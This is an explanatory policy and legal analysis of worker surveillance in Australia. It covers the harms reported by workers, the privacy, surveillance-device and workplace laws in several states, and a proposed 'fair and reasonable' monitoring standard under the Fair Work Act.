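Farthing and colleagues had collected similar accounts in March. One Australian worker said, "I feel like a robot. I feel constantly monitored". The Trades Hall Council also reported a workplace where surveillance had created a "highly dysfunctional and negative" environment. One worker there died by suicide, and two others were on suicide watch. A suicide usually has several causes, and a short summary from a union can't establish how much the surveillance contributed. An employer or regulator hearing such a report would still have good reason to investigate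 at once.

Testimony like this can reveal harms that a survey would miss because nobody thought to ask about them, and it can show how those harms happen. The Zoom case fits the theory about lost autonomy, and the warehouse workers' shame fits the idea that people take monitoring as a sign of distrust.

The report is much less useful for separating the effects of monitoring from those of other working conditions. The warehouse workers may have panicked because of the tool, an unreachable target, fear of losing insecure work, or all three. Sick leave records from before and after the employer introduced the tool would help, as would a comparison with a similar warehouse that didn't use it. The published accounts include neither, and they don't give the employers' side.

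The Finance Sector Union's 2025 survey comes closer to measuring these effects. More than half of respondents reported that surveillance negatively affected them and their work. That share is too large to dismiss, but it relies on respondents' own judgement of what caused their difficulties.

### Who is affected most

Equitable Growth (2024), a US research organisation, found in a national survey that workers of all backgrounds and income levels experience automated management and surveillance, but that non-White workers report more of it. This correlation could arise because employers monitor some occupations more closely than others. A researcher similarly told GAO that workers of certain ethnicities disproportionately hold jobs in which such tools assess their performance.

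According to Farthing and colleagues, low-skilled workers and those with little bargaining power, including young people, women and migrants, face more surveillance and are more likely to suffer from it. Women are also more likely to have flexible work arrangements, so they have more to lose when an employer monitors people at home.

The same software can measure some workers less accurately than others. Voice software may mistake an accent for unclear speech or a failure to follow the call script. Productivity tools may miss work such as building relationships and helping colleagues, which women often do, according to one researcher who spoke to GAO. An employer who relies on such a tool could promote the wrong person even if the tool is accurate about every task it counts.

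If an employer bases its target picking time on a trial group of mostly young and fit workers, older workers may fail to meet it. They may also skip breaks they need for their health so that the software doesn't mark them as unproductive. Workers with disability may be afraid to ask for an adjustment, and the employer may then record them as low performers.

The evidence for these effects is uneven. GAO reviewed 26 studies on employment opportunities. Five found negative effects for women, two found problems for older workers, and two found that some tools could misjudge the performance of Black workers. Much of the remaining evidence is the opinion of researchers and advocates, and nearly all of it is American. The findings are still a reason for Australian employers to check their own scores for differences between groups, which is fairly easy if they keep the records.

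Some technology may help older workers and workers with disability. One researcher told GAO about systems that locate warehouse workers and bring goods to them, which may reduce injuries in these groups.

### Union activity

Monitoring can also affect whether workers organise. Farthing and colleagues write that software can check workers' emails for the word "union", and that data analysis can predict who may be involved in one. They add that some employers have used such tools to identify and penalise workers for union involvement, though they don't name the employers. Prediction is in one respect more worrying than a keyword search, because an employer could act against someone who has not yet joined a union, and she would have little chance of proving the reason.

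Monitoring may also discourage workers from talking about unions, even when nobody is using it to look for union members. If a warehouse records every conversation through headsets, a worker might not ask a colleague about joining. This effect would be hard to measure because it consists of conversations that never take place. Unions have an interest in the subject, but they are also the organisations most likely to notice the effect.

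Monitoring can also provoke workers to resist, and at Woolworths it helped to bring on a strike. Those workers could act together, whereas a casual worker with no union at her workplace is more likely to put up with the monitoring or leave.

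## What Australian law allows now

A worker who objects to monitoring may have legal options besides resigning, but these depend on where she works, what her employer records and whether she is an employee. No single Australian statute governs worker monitoring. Federal law covers personal information and dismissal, state and territory laws cover surveillance devices, and safety laws cover harm from the way people work.

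### The Privacy Act and its exemptions

The federal Privacy Act sets rules for collecting, using, securing and disclosing personal information. An organisation covered by the Act may collect only information it reasonably needs, must tell people that it is collecting it, and usually needs consent to collect sensitive information such as fingerprints. People can complain to the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which can investigate and order compensation.

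Two exemptions remove much of this protection at work. The Act doesn't apply to most businesses with an annual turnover of $3 million or less. The employee records exemption covers larger private employers when what they do relates directly to both the employment relationship and an employee record they hold. A federal parliamentary committee said this makes the privacy rules "discretionary and unenforceable" for most organisations that hold worker data.

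The exemption has limits. An employer that sells staff data to an advertiser would struggle to link the sale to the employment relationship, and a recording of a worker's children isn't a record of her employment. The exemption also covers only current and former employees, so an independent contractor at a large company can have stronger privacy rights than the company's own employees.

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act will have to explain in their privacy policies how they use computer programs to make decisions that could significantly affect people. The policies may tell workers little, because they can be very general and the employee records exemption could still apply.

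### The right to sue for a serious invasion of privacy

Since 10 June 2025, people have been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy. The claim can concern misuse of information or intrusion into someone's private life, such as secretly listening to her at home. The person suing has to show that:

- she could reasonably expect privacy in the circumstances
- the invasion was serious
- the other side acted intentionally or recklessly
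- the public interest in her privacy outweighs any competing public interest.

A worker who sues her employer for invading her privacy doesn't have to prove damage. A court can award compensation or order the employer to stop the monitoring or destroy the material it collected. The Privacy Act's exemptions for small businesses and employee records don't block the claim, and contractors and family members can sue too.

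Consent is a defence, and a clear monitoring policy could make it harder for a worker to show that she expected privacy. She must generally sue within one year of learning of the invasion and within three years of the invasion itself, even if she discovers it later than that. The right to sue took effect in June 2025 and doesn't cover earlier invasions. If Safetrac had stopped its recordings by 2 June, as it says, they ended about a week too early to be covered.

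Suing is expensive, and a worker who still has her job may not want to take her employer to court. The new right is probably most useful in shocking cases or to people who have already left their jobs.

### State surveillance devices laws

Every state and territory has a general law on surveillance devices that also applies to employers. These laws are strictest about audio surveillance.

New South Wales' *Surveillance Devices Act 2007* makes it a crime to knowingly use a device to record a private conversation without the necessary consent, even if the person recording is taking part in it. The maximum penalty is five years in prison for a person, or 500 penalty units for a company, which is $55,000 at the state's long-standing rate of $110 a unit. Possessing an unlawful recording, or passing it on, can be a separate crime. Directors and managers are liable if they knowingly authorised the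 offence.

The same Act is much weaker on cameras and computers. Its camera offence applies only if someone enters premises, or interferes with a vehicle or object, without permission. The computer offence has a similar requirement, so an employer that installs software on its own laptop can argue that it controls the machine and needs nobody else's permission.

Victoria's law requires consent to track a person's location or to record private conversations and activities. But "private" is defined narrowly, and the Parliament of Victoria found that most workplace surveillance falls outside the definition. Maurice Blackburn's *Surveillance in the workplace*, an article from a law firm that represents workers, describes an employee at a clothing manufacturer whose manager had screens in his office that showed almost every move his staff made. The firm considered this unsettling but probably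 lawful, because people in an open office can expect others to see them. Victoria's rules on computer surveillance apply only to law enforcement officers.

Queensland's *Invasion of Privacy Act 1971* covers only listening devices. Secretly recording other people's private conversations is punishable by up to two years in prison or a fine of 40 penalty units, but people can record conversations they take part in. Yvette D'Ath, then the state's attorney-general, said the Act doesn't regulate optical, tracking or data surveillance devices, so people often have to rely on the Criminal Code or on older civil claims such as trespass and nuisance (First5000, *Queensland civil and workplace surveillance laws under the microscope*).

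### The workplace laws of New South Wales and the ACT

New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory (ACT) also have laws specifically about surveillance at work. New South Wales' *Workplace Surveillance Act 2005* covers cameras, computer monitoring and tracking devices. Sound recording falls under the state's general surveillance law, so an employer that records video with sound has to comply with both laws.

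The employer must give each employee written notice at least 14 days before the surveillance starts, unless she agrees to a shorter period. A new employee must receive it before she starts work if surveillance is already under way. An email is enough. The notice has to state:

- the kind of surveillance: camera, computer or tracking
- how the employer will carry it out
- when it will start
- whether it will be continuous or intermittent
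- whether it will be ongoing or end after a set period.

Each kind of surveillance has a further requirement. Cameras must be visible, with signs at every entrance. A tracked vehicle must carry a notice. Computer monitoring must follow a policy, and the employer must tell staff about it in a way that makes it reasonable to assume they understand it. Mentioning the policy only in a clause deep in a long handbook may not be enough.

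The camera rule suits an office better than a home. Read literally, it would require an employer that uses a home worker's webcam for surveillance to put a sign at each entrance to the place where she works.

#### When surveillance becomes covert

In New South Wales, surveillance of an employee at work is legally covert if it breaks the notice rules. Even a camera in plain view can count as covert if the employer did not put up the required sign.

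Covert surveillance is an offence unless a magistrate has authorised it. The employer must explain why it suspects particular employees of unlawful activity at work and state whether it has tried other ways to investigate. The magistrate must consider how serious the suspected activity is and whether the surveillance would intrude too much on anyone's privacy. The forms are in New South Wales' *Workplace Surveillance Regulation 2022*.

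An authority normally lasts no more than 30 days. The magistrate appoints a supervisor for the surveillance, who may give the employer only the footage relevant to unlawful activity. The supervisor must destroy any footage not needed as evidence within three months of the authority's expiry. Anyone the employer disciplines can ask to see the relevant parts of the record.

A shop owner who suspects a named employee of stealing from the stockroom can ask a magistrate to authorise covert surveillance, but the magistrate can't authorise it to check how well or how quickly someone works.

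Employers also have a defence if they acted solely to protect the security of the workplace or the people in it. They must show that there was a real and significant risk, and that they told staff about the surveillance in writing beforehand.

#### What employers may do with the records

The rules on using records are looser than the rules on notice. An employer in New South Wales may use records from properly notified surveillance for any legitimate purpose related to employment or to its business, and the notice doesn't have to state a purpose. A company could therefore lawfully install cameras for safety and later use the footage for discipline.

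One partial safeguard is that staff, or a body representing a substantial number of them, can agree to surveillance for a purpose other than watching employees, such as catching shoplifters. The agreement replaces the usual notice requirements only if the employer keeps to it. If a supermarket relied on such an agreement for its checkout cameras, using them to count cashiers' mistakes could put it in breach.

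Employers generally can't use work devices for surveillance of employees who are not at work, but there is an exception for monitoring computers and other equipment that the employer supplies. The notice rules apply only while the employee is at work, so an employer may be able to monitor a company laptop on an employee's day off without giving notice.

#### How the ACT differs

The Australian Capital Territory's *Workplace Privacy Act 2011* also requires 14 days' notice, but it protects independent contractors as well as employees. The notice must identify who will ordinarily be under surveillance and the purposes for which the employer may use the records. Because the notice must state those purposes, using the records for a new one is harder to defend than in New South Wales.

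ACT employers must also consult workers in good faith for at least the 14-day notice period, according to My Business' *Work Camera Surveillance Notice*, a guide for employers. Workers can't veto the surveillance, but they can ask why an alternative such as a swipe card wouldn't be enough. The Act also provides for a regulator and inspectors, so workers don't have to bring every case themselves.

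### Cameras in changing rooms

New South Wales bans employers from using camera, computer or tracking surveillance on employees in changing rooms, toilets and showers at work. The ban applies even if the employer gives notice or has a magistrate's authority. The maximum penalty is 50 penalty units, or $5,500 at $110 a unit. The ACT also prohibits surveillance in private areas.

Victoria bans cameras and listening devices in workplace toilets, washrooms, changing rooms and lactation rooms, even if workers consent. *Uniform workplace surveillance laws*, from the ALRC, the federal government's law reform adviser, identifies this as the state's only offence specific to workers.

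Queensland has no equivalent workplace ban, but its Criminal Code makes it an offence to film people without their consent in a private place where a reasonable adult would expect privacy.

If the fast-food chain in the October report did film staff in a changing room to keep them off their phones, that purpose would not make the filming legal in New South Wales, Victoria or the ACT.

### Safety law and the Fair Work Act

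Employers have a general duty to protect workers' safety and their physical and mental health as far as is reasonably practicable. Safe Work Australia, the national safety policy body, told the federal committee that employers should manage risks from new software the same way they manage risks from machinery (Parliament of Australia). A safety regulator can act when a productivity target leads people to skip breaks and injure themselves, even if the employer fully disclosed the monitoring.

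New South Wales made this duty more specific in February 2026, when its parliament passed amendments on "digital work systems". The term covers algorithms, AI, automation and online platforms. A business that uses such a system to allocate work must consider whether it creates a risk of:

- excessive or unreasonable workloads
- excessive or unreasonable use of metrics to track performance
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance
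- unlawful discrimination.

Union officials who hold safety entry permits will be able to inspect a system if they suspect a breach. As of May 2026, the government had not set a start date for most of the amendments, and the inspection powers also depended on guidelines from the state safety regulator.

The Fair Work Act doesn't regulate monitoring directly. Its rules on worker data are limited to record-keeping, according to the Parliament of Australia, and it leaves the states free to pass their own surveillance laws. The Act protects workers mainly after an employer has acted on the data it recorded. An eligible employee has 21 days to challenge a dismissal at the Fair Work Commission, which decides whether it was harsh, unjust or unreasonable. The Commission can order the employer to reinstate the employee or pay up to 26 weeks' wages. A contractor can't bring that claim, although some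 gig workers have been able to challenge unfair removal from a platform since February 2025.

The Act also bars employers from punishing people for joining a union or making a complaint about their work. Once a worker shows that she complained and then lost her job, the employer has to prove that the complaint wasn't a reason. That would help a worker sacked for objecting to monitoring, but not one who merely disliked it.

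### Notice, consent and "fictitious consent"

Notice and consent do different things in these laws. An employer gives notice by telling workers what it will do. Consent requires their agreement.

| Law | Does the employer have to give notice? | What difference does consent make? |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Act | Yes, where no exemption applies | Usually needed for sensitive information |
| Right to sue | No, but a clear policy may weaken a claim | It is a defence |
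| Victorian devices law | No general duty | Needed for private conversations, private activities and location tracking |
| Queensland devices law | No | One participant's consent is enough for sound |
| New South Wales workplace law | 14 days | Not needed, but can shorten the notice period |
| ACT workplace law | 14 days, with consultation | Not needed, but can shorten the notice period |

Farthing and colleagues call workers' consent "fictitious" because workers often don't know what they are agreeing to and could lose their jobs if they refuse. Lisa Heap of the Centre for Future Work told the federal committee that software providers also rely on the extremely broad waivers workers sign.

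The Fair Work Commission has accepted part of this argument. In *Lee v Superior Wood* (2019), a full bench found that a Queensland sawmill had unfairly dismissed a worker who refused to have his fingerprints scanned for an attendance system. The company couldn't rely on the employee records exemption because it didn't yet hold his fingerprints, so it needed his consent under the Privacy Act. The bench thought that consent given under threat of dismissal would probably not have been genuine.

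The decision is important because it limits the exemption when data is collected. It does less for workers who give in and use the scanner, because their employer then holds the record.

In Queensland, a worker's consent to recording can also make it lawful for her employer to record the person she is talking to, even if that person hasn't consented. The same may be true in New South Wales if the employer doesn't intend to pass the recording to outsiders. Victoria requires consent from each participant, so a clause in an employee's contract can't give consent for anyone else in the conversation, such as her husband.

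The criticism applies less well to the New South Wales workplace law. The Parliament of Victoria describes that law as based on consent, but an employer there can normally start monitoring after 14 days' notice, whether or not anyone agrees. Workers therefore have no say, which is a different problem from being held to an agreement they didn't really make.

Workers can sometimes consent freely. For example, a driver who can switch off a van's tracker after hours without penalty has a real choice. Consent also means more when the employer offers an alternative, such as a swipe card instead of a fingerprint reader.

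### One laptop in three cities

Suppose a national company with 200 staff secretly installs software on the laptop of an employee who works from home. During working hours, the software records her screen and every sound near the microphone, including calls with clients and a lunchtime conversation with her partner. Her contract says only that the company "may monitor the use of its systems". A manager listens to the recordings, decides she isn't working hard enough and dismisses her.

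| | Sydney | Melbourne | Brisbane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording her private conversations | Crime | Crime | Crime |
| Recording her screen | Offence under the workplace law | No specific state offence | No specific state offence |
| Who can start a case over the screen recording | The employee, her union's secretary, or someone with official consent | Nobody under state surveillance law | Nobody under state surveillance law |
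| Using the recordings against her | Unlawful for the screen recording; sharing the sound is generally a crime | Sharing the sound is generally a crime | Sharing the sound is generally a crime, and courts generally can't hear it as evidence |

In Sydney, she can report the sound recording to the police, but a prosecution needs the written consent of the state's attorney-general. If the prosecution succeeds, the court can order the company to give up or destroy the recordings.

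The screen recording is covert surveillance because the company gave no proper notice and had no magistrate's authority. Working at home doesn't change this, since the law covers any place where an employee is working. In New South Wales, she can start a prosecution herself without involving the attorney-general, and so can the secretary of a union whose members are affected. The maximum fine for the surveillance is 50 penalty units. Using the recording to discipline her is a separate offence, with a maximum of 20. Any fine goes to the state, so she would need another claim to get compensation.

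In Melbourne, she can report the sound recording to the police. The screen recording is harder to challenge because Victoria's computer surveillance rules don't apply to private employers. If the company had taken only the screenshots, it would probably not have committed a state surveillance offence.

The law is similar in Brisbane. The police can investigate the sound recording, and company executives may be liable if they authorised it. The manager generally can't give evidence in civil or criminal proceedings about private conversations he learned of through the illegal recording, unless one of the people in the conversation agrees (Queensland). State surveillance law doesn't restrict the screenshots.

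Several federal options are the same in all three cities. She can sue for a serious invasion of privacy, and so can her partner. She has a good case over the audio, since few people expect their employer to listen to them at lunch in their own home. Her case over the screenshots is less certain, because she was using a company laptop and her contract mentioned monitoring.

She can also complain to the federal privacy regulator. The company will probably rely on the employee records exemption, but she can cite *Lee* to argue that the exemption didn't cover the original collection. Her partner's complaint is stronger because he was never an employee.

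She can challenge her dismissal at the Fair Work Commission if she has worked there long enough, usually six months at a company of this size. She can also claim workers' compensation if the surveillance made her ill. These claims may be worth more to her than any fine, but they have separate deadlines and go to separate bodies. The 21-day deadline for the dismissal claim may pass while she is still finding out what the software recorded.

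If she were an independent contractor, she could not claim unfair dismissal and, in Sydney, would probably lose the protection of the workplace surveillance law. She could still sue, and the company could no longer rely on the employee records exemption.

### Monitoring evidence in courts and tribunals

Disputes over how employers can use surveillance information come up regularly, according to Mondaq's *NSW government bulletin part 1 workplace surveillance in New South Wales*. Employers have used computer records to win cases when the records were detailed and the rules were clear.

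In *Griffiths v Rose* (2011), a public servant had used his work laptop at home to look at pornography over his own internet connection, and his department's software had captured images of his screen. He argued that the monitoring breached the Privacy Act. The Federal Court disagreed, finding that the collection wasn't unfair because the department had warned staff that it monitored their computer use. A warning can therefore help an employer a great deal, even when the worker is at home.

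In *Cheikho v Insurance Australia Group Services* (2023), an insurer had reviewed a home-based consultant's computer activity over 49 working days and dismissed her. The records indicated that she hadn't worked her full hours on 44 of those days. She disputed the data, but the Fair Work Commission accepted it and upheld the dismissal. A record this long is much better evidence than one from a single afternoon, but keystrokes are a poor measure of work in many other jobs.

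Neither case settles what happens when an employer has hidden its software. The Fair Work Commission isn't bound by the ordinary rules of evidence, so it can admit an unlawfully collected recording in an unfair dismissal case. Courts in New South Wales, Victoria and the ACT can admit improperly obtained evidence if the benefit of admitting it outweighs the harm of accepting evidence obtained that way.

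Surveillance laws can impose stricter limits. Without a magistrate's authority, an employer in New South Wales can generally use covert camera, computer or tracking records only in connection with a criminal offence. The company could commit an offence by producing the screenshots from the Sydney laptop to defend the dismissal, even if a tribunal were willing to look at them. Queensland's ban on evidence is also strict, but it covers only private conversations.

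### Would enforcement be enough?

Some of the worst practices may already be illegal, which is an argument for enforcing existing laws before passing new ones. Tse reports that research by Working Women Queensland and the law firm Wotton Kearney found that AI monitoring tools may already breach employment and human rights legislation. For instance, discrimination law can apply to a scoring system that disadvantages workers with disability, even if the law wasn't written with AI in mind.

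Employers also worry that new surveillance rules could conflict with their other duties. Ai Group (2024), an employer association, told the Victorian inquiry that surveillance helps employers prevent injuries and sexual harassment, manage misconduct and keep the records the Fair Work Act requires. It argued that surveillance law must not stop them from meeting those obligations. For example, a company that must investigate harassment in a work chat needs to read the messages.

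The case for better enforcement is strongest for secret sound recording, which was a crime in all three cities. More prosecutions could deter it, but they are harder to bring in New South Wales because they need the attorney-general's consent. Small fines also weaken the law, since a company with thousands of staff could treat $5,500 as a minor cost. However, a conviction would damage the company's reputation, and directors who knowingly approved the surveillance could face penalties themselves.

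Enforcement also depends on someone discovering the monitoring. Farthing and colleagues write that workers find it very hard to gather evidence about these tools. The right to prosecute in New South Wales is of little use to an employee who doesn't know the software is running. An inspector who can demand records could help more, and the ACT's law provides for inspectors.

But stricter enforcement would not make the Melbourne and Brisbane screenshots an offence under state surveillance law, and it would do little about monitoring that an employer has properly disclosed. In Sydney, a company can email its staff a valid notice and policy and, 14 days later, start taking a screenshot of every work computer once a minute. The workplace surveillance law doesn't require the company to show that it needs the screenshots.

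## The proposed "fair and reasonable" test

The institute's October proposal would amend the Fair Work Act to require that monitoring be "fair and reasonable". That company could not meet this standard with a valid notice, workers' agreement or a clear policy alone.

### How the parts fit together

The standard would be general, and awards, agreements and guidance would supply the detail. For example, an enterprise agreement could limit screenshots to staff who handle clients' money. A modern award could set a similar limit for a whole industry, including businesses where nobody belongs to a union. Regulators would publish guidance on applying the standard. EconoTimes describes awards and agreements as adding protections, so a workplace agreement presumably couldn't provide less protection than the standard.

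A worker who thought the screenshots excessive could complain to the Fair Work Commission through a dedicated channel. At present, the Commission usually deals with monitoring only after someone has lost a job over it. The published accounts don't specify what the Commission could order. One possible model is the Fair Work Act's stop-bullying rules, which let the Commission order bullying to stop but not award money. A similar order would help a worker who wants to keep her job without the screenshots, but would do little for someone the monitoring had already made ill.

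A minister could also prohibit products that pose an unacceptable risk to workers' rights, after consulting the public and regulators. None of these recommendations had become law when the institute published them.

The News International reports a duty to justify surveillance but does not say who would have to prove what in a dispute. A worker who had to prove that the screenshots were unreasonable would need evidence that the company holds, such as the software's settings and the recordings. If the burden of proof were on the company instead, it would have to produce that evidence or lose.

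The Victorian inquiry recommended requiring employers to demonstrate that surveillance is reasonable, necessary and proportionate, according to OHS Reps' *Federal and Victorian Governments Announce Laws Against Intrusive Workplace Surveillance*. A petition on the campaign site Megaphone also calls for employers to have to prove why their surveillance is necessary. The institute's reasoning is similar, since Farthing and colleagues expect an employer to be able to explain how monitoring will achieve its purpose. The Fair Work Act already puts this kind of burden on employers by making them prove that they didn't dismiss someone for complaining.

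### The human rights reasoning

"Fair and reasonable" is vague on its own. Farthing and colleagues define it using a three-step test from international human rights law. They say some other countries have already put this test into their own laws.

The first step is to identify a legitimate purpose. Employers have fairly broad discretion here, but a worker being on work time isn't a sufficient reason to monitor her. Legitimate purposes include checking whether she is doing her job and keeping her safe, but not finding out her religion or sexual orientation.

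The next consideration is the effect on workers' rights. An employer can limit most rights, including privacy, if it has a good enough reason, but a few rights allow no exceptions. For example, Farthing and colleagues say no business purpose could justify monitoring workers to stop them from leaving the premises, because this could be a form of arbitrary detention.

Finally, any limit on a right must be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. Each word has its own meaning:

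- **Reasonable** means that the monitoring has a rational connection to its purpose. A company worried about the security of its laptops can't use that as a reason to put cameras in its cars.
- **Necessary** means that no less intrusive method would achieve the purpose.
- **Proportionate** means that the harm isn't too great for the benefit. This depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, whether some groups are at greater risk, and whether there are safeguards, such as a chance to challenge a decision based on AI.

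Suppose the company in Sydney says its screenshots protect client data. That is a legitimate purpose, and the screenshots are rationally connected to it because they might reveal a leak. But software that stops staff from sending client files outside the company could prevent the leak without recording everything else on their screens. Taking a screenshot of every computer once a minute would therefore probably fail the necessity requirement. Taking screenshots of one employee's computer for a month, on specific evidence that she is selling client lists, might pass.

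### The matching test for the Privacy Act

In March, Farthing and colleagues listed seven matters that a decision-maker could consider under the similar test that the federal government has promised for the Privacy Act:

- whether the person would reasonably expect the organisation to collect, use or disclose the information
- the kind, sensitivity and amount of information
- whether the organisation reasonably needs it for its functions and activities (for a government agency, a direct relation to them may be enough)
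- the risk of unjustified harm
- whether the effect on privacy is proportionate to the benefit
- the best interests of the child, if the information is about a child
- the aims of the Privacy Act.

The matters on the list are not weighted, and a decision-maker "may" consider each one, so two careful people could reach different answers. The item about children is relevant to work because fast-food chains employ many teenagers and a microphone in an employee's home can record their family.

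Reasonable expectation is a weak protection at work. Farthing and colleagues acknowledge that an employer's notices and policies influence what workers can reasonably expect. An employer could make intrusive monitoring more expected by announcing it. If most call centres took screenshots, their staff would come to expect it, and they could object only under the test's other items.

Farthing and colleagues also give consent a small role. They call workers' consent fictitious but list consent processes among the possible safeguards. These positions are compatible if consent counts only when the worker has a real alternative and never justifies monitoring by itself.

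The government published its draft law, the *Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026* (Attorney-General's Department, 2026), on 31 August 2026. Farthing and colleagues had already printed this list, so the final wording may differ. In *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (Attorney-General's portfolio, 2026), the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, said the test would stop companies from justifying the collection of more information than they need. According to *Avoiding the regulatory whack-a-mole* (Hamilton Locke, 2026), the test would replace several of the Act's existing privacy principles.

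IDM's *Australia is eyeing a world‑first ‘fair and reasonable’ test for data collection* (2026) calls the test a world first that could bypass many of the loopholes companies use. That label is debatable because European Union law already requires organisations to process personal data fairly.

Public comment closed on 18 September. The Attorney-General's Department's consultation page, *Privacy Reform* (2026), described the bill as subject to further government consideration. Thomsons' *A further stage of privacy reform* (2026) reported that the government aimed to legislate by December 2026.

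### What changed between March and October

The March proposal built on the Privacy Act test and would have defined in law what general terms such as "unjustified adverse impact or harm" mean in the workplace. The October version, in the Fair Work Act, avoids the employee records exemption.

The move has other advantages for workers. The Fair Work Act applies to small private employers, many of which are exempt from the Privacy Act. A monitoring standard could also cover observation that leaves no record. The Privacy Act's collection rules apply only when an organisation collects information for a record or a publication. The employer of the young worker who had to stay on Zoom all day was monitoring her, but if nobody recorded her, it may not have collected information in the legal sense.

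The disadvantage is that a duty in the Fair Work Act would fall on the employer, while worker data often ends up with software companies and data brokers. The Privacy Act can apply to those companies directly. Workers would therefore benefit from both tests, but employers would have to comply with both.

### The institute's four examples

In March, Farthing and colleagues applied the Privacy Act criteria to four imaginary cases. Their conclusions suggest how the institute would interpret the same words in the Fair Work Act.

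| Monitoring | In its favour | Against it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS in delivery vans | Clear purposes, a policy, a dashboard notice, an off switch for private use | Could reveal private trips if left on | Legitimate |
| Face recognition for attendance | Employers may check attendance | Sensitive data; swipe cards would do; no real choice | Illegitimate |
| Recording hotline calls for training | Staff and callers know; covers only work calls | Captures everything said on the call | Legitimate |
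| AI scoring of "negative sentiment" in calls | Employers may check call quality | Unreliable, opaque and possibly discriminatory; customer surveys would do | Illegitimate |

In the van example, managers may review the data for training or after a safety incident, and drivers have a say in the review. If a manager later used the same data to time drivers' lunch breaks, the company would have to justify that use separately, because the criteria apply to each use of information as well as to its collection. This requirement would protect against purpose creep more strongly than the New South Wales workplace law does.

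The clothing store does nearly everything wrong. It sends staff a policy, installs the cameras the next day, and tells a worker who objects that she can look for another job. Offering her a swipe card would help, but Farthing and colleagues would still require a strong justification for biometrics, such as the heightened security risk that a laboratory storing dangerous viruses might face.

The call centre that scores sentiment fails the test because its software automatically marks down staff it labels negative, and nobody can tell how it assigns the labels. A company that used the labels only to choose which calls a supervisor should listen to, and not to rate staff, would have a better case. It would still analyse workers' tone all day, but a wrong label would waste a few minutes of a supervisor's time rather than lose a worker a bonus.

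### A harder case: the supermarket cashier

These examples are fairly easy to judge because each has either good safeguards or an obvious alternative. The cashier who received a final written warning for a 0.18 percent error rate is a harder case, and the published accounts of *Drawing the Line* don't report how the institute's test would apply to her.

The purpose is legitimate, since a supermarket can try to make sure customers pay the right price. Scanning is also central to a cashier's job. Farthing and colleagues consider monitoring tasks more likely to be legitimate than monitoring a worker's personal characteristics, and a scanning error reveals little about the cashier's private life.

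Necessity is harder to judge. A supervisor could check a sample of items instead, but because errors are so rare, measuring a rate of about 0.18 percent to within 0.05 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, would require checking roughly 27,600 items. At 5,000 items a shift, the supervisor would have to stand beside one cashier for five and a half shifts. Most people would find this at least as intrusive as a camera.

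But the supermarket may not need a precise figure for each cashier. To find out how much stock it is losing, it could check 1,380 items from each of 20 cashiers and get an equally precise figure for the group. It would need individual figures only to train or discipline people.

Suppose the items cost $5 on average. A cashier who scans 5,000 of them in a shift handles $25,000 of goods and makes about nine errors. Even if every error let an item leave the shop unpaid for, the loss would be $45, and some errors probably overcharge the customer instead. A short conversation about difficult barcodes would be proportionate to that loss. A final written warning puts her job at risk, which is hard to justify unless her colleagues make far fewer errors or the pattern suggests that she is letting friends take things for free.

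So the counting could well pass the test if staff know about it, but the warning would probably fail. The test might not cover the warning, though, depending on how Parliament drafts it. If "monitoring" means only observing people, the Commission could find the cameras reasonable and have no power over how the supermarket used the count. The cashier couldn't claim unfair dismissal either, because she still has her job. To help her, the test would have to cover the use of monitoring data as well as its collection.

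### Certainty for employers

The institute presents its proposal as good for employers as well as workers. In March, its co-director, Edward Santow, told Information Age that employers too often "simply don't know where the line is" between lawful monitoring and unlawful surveillance. A broad standard doesn't solve that problem immediately, because a manager can't be sure a tribunal will agree that her monitoring is proportionate, whereas she can easily check whether 14 days have passed.

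The Fair Work Act already has an equally general test for dismissals, "harsh, unjust or unreasonable", but years of decisions have shown employers what it usually requires. Decisions on monitoring would clarify the proposed test in the same way, though the first employers to face complaints would bear more of the risk. Guidance could help them by listing practices that normally pass, such as a visible camera over a till, and practices that normally fail, such as a microphone in a home. Fixed rules would be more certain, but employers can comply with them and still monitor people excessively, as happened with the screenshots in Sydney.

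Two tests with the same name could create new uncertainty, because the privacy regulator and the Fair Work Commission could interpret the same words differently. *Australia publishes initial proposals for second wave of Privacy Act reforms* (Ford, 2026) explains that the Privacy Act version would require organisations to assess whether their handling of data is fair and reasonable in practice. State laws would also remain unless the states agreed to change them, so a company with offices in Sydney and Melbourne would gain a common minimum standard but still have two sets of state rules.

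### Monitoring the worker doesn't know about

The staff that Safetrac recorded could not have used a complaints channel during the first weeks of recording, however good the legal test was. Putting the burden of proof on the employer wouldn't help either, because it matters only after someone has complained.

The duty to consult employees would reveal monitoring by employers who obey the law. To catch employers who break it, someone must be able to inspect their systems without waiting for a worker to notice the monitoring. The Fair Work Ombudsman, the federal workplace regulator, already has inspectors who can enter workplaces and demand records. If Parliament let them enforce the new standard, they could check the software at a sample of workplaces.

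New South Wales has chosen to rely on inspections by union officials. The Policymaker's *Digitisation, not dehumanisation* argues that this doesn't give unions unrestricted access to a company's sensitive technology. But officials must suspect a breach before they can inspect, and well-hidden software may never give them a reason to. Random inspections would probably work better against covert monitoring, even though inspectors could visit only a small share of employers.

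### The Commission's workload

The published accounts of the October proposal don't mention extra staff or money for the Fair Work Commission. More than 14 million people work in Australia. If one in 1,000 complained each year, the Commission would receive about 14,000 new cases.

The workload depends on how many cases settle. If nine in ten settled by conciliation and each of the rest needed a half-day hearing, the hearings would take 700 days a year. That would occupy about three Commission members, each sitting 220 days a year, not counting time spent writing decisions. If only half settled, the hearings would occupy 16 members.

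Many complaints would concern the same system, which could reduce the number of hearings. If 500 warehouse workers object to one pick-rate program, the Commission could settle their complaints in a single case. That case would be complicated because Commission members, who know workplaces well, would also have to judge whether an error rate or a sentiment score is reliable, and a software company overseas may hold the evidence. They would probably need independent technical experts.

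### Contractors and others outside the Act

Most of the Fair Work Act protects only employees, so an amendment that used the Act's usual definitions would leave out contractors, including many of the remote workers the institute is concerned about. The published accounts don't make clear whether the proposed amendment would cover contractors, and Information Age uses both "workers" and "employees" to describe the same recommendation.

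Parliament could reuse the definition of "worker" in the Act's stop-bullying rules, which comes from safety law and includes contractors and their staff. A courier could then complain about a platform's face checks. But the more detailed rules would be in modern awards and enterprise agreements, which apply to employees, so contractors would be covered only by the general standard.

The test would also exclude some employees. The Fair Work Act doesn't cover most state public servants outside Victoria, so a nurse at a public hospital in Sydney would need New South Wales to adopt a matching rule.

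### Employers' objections

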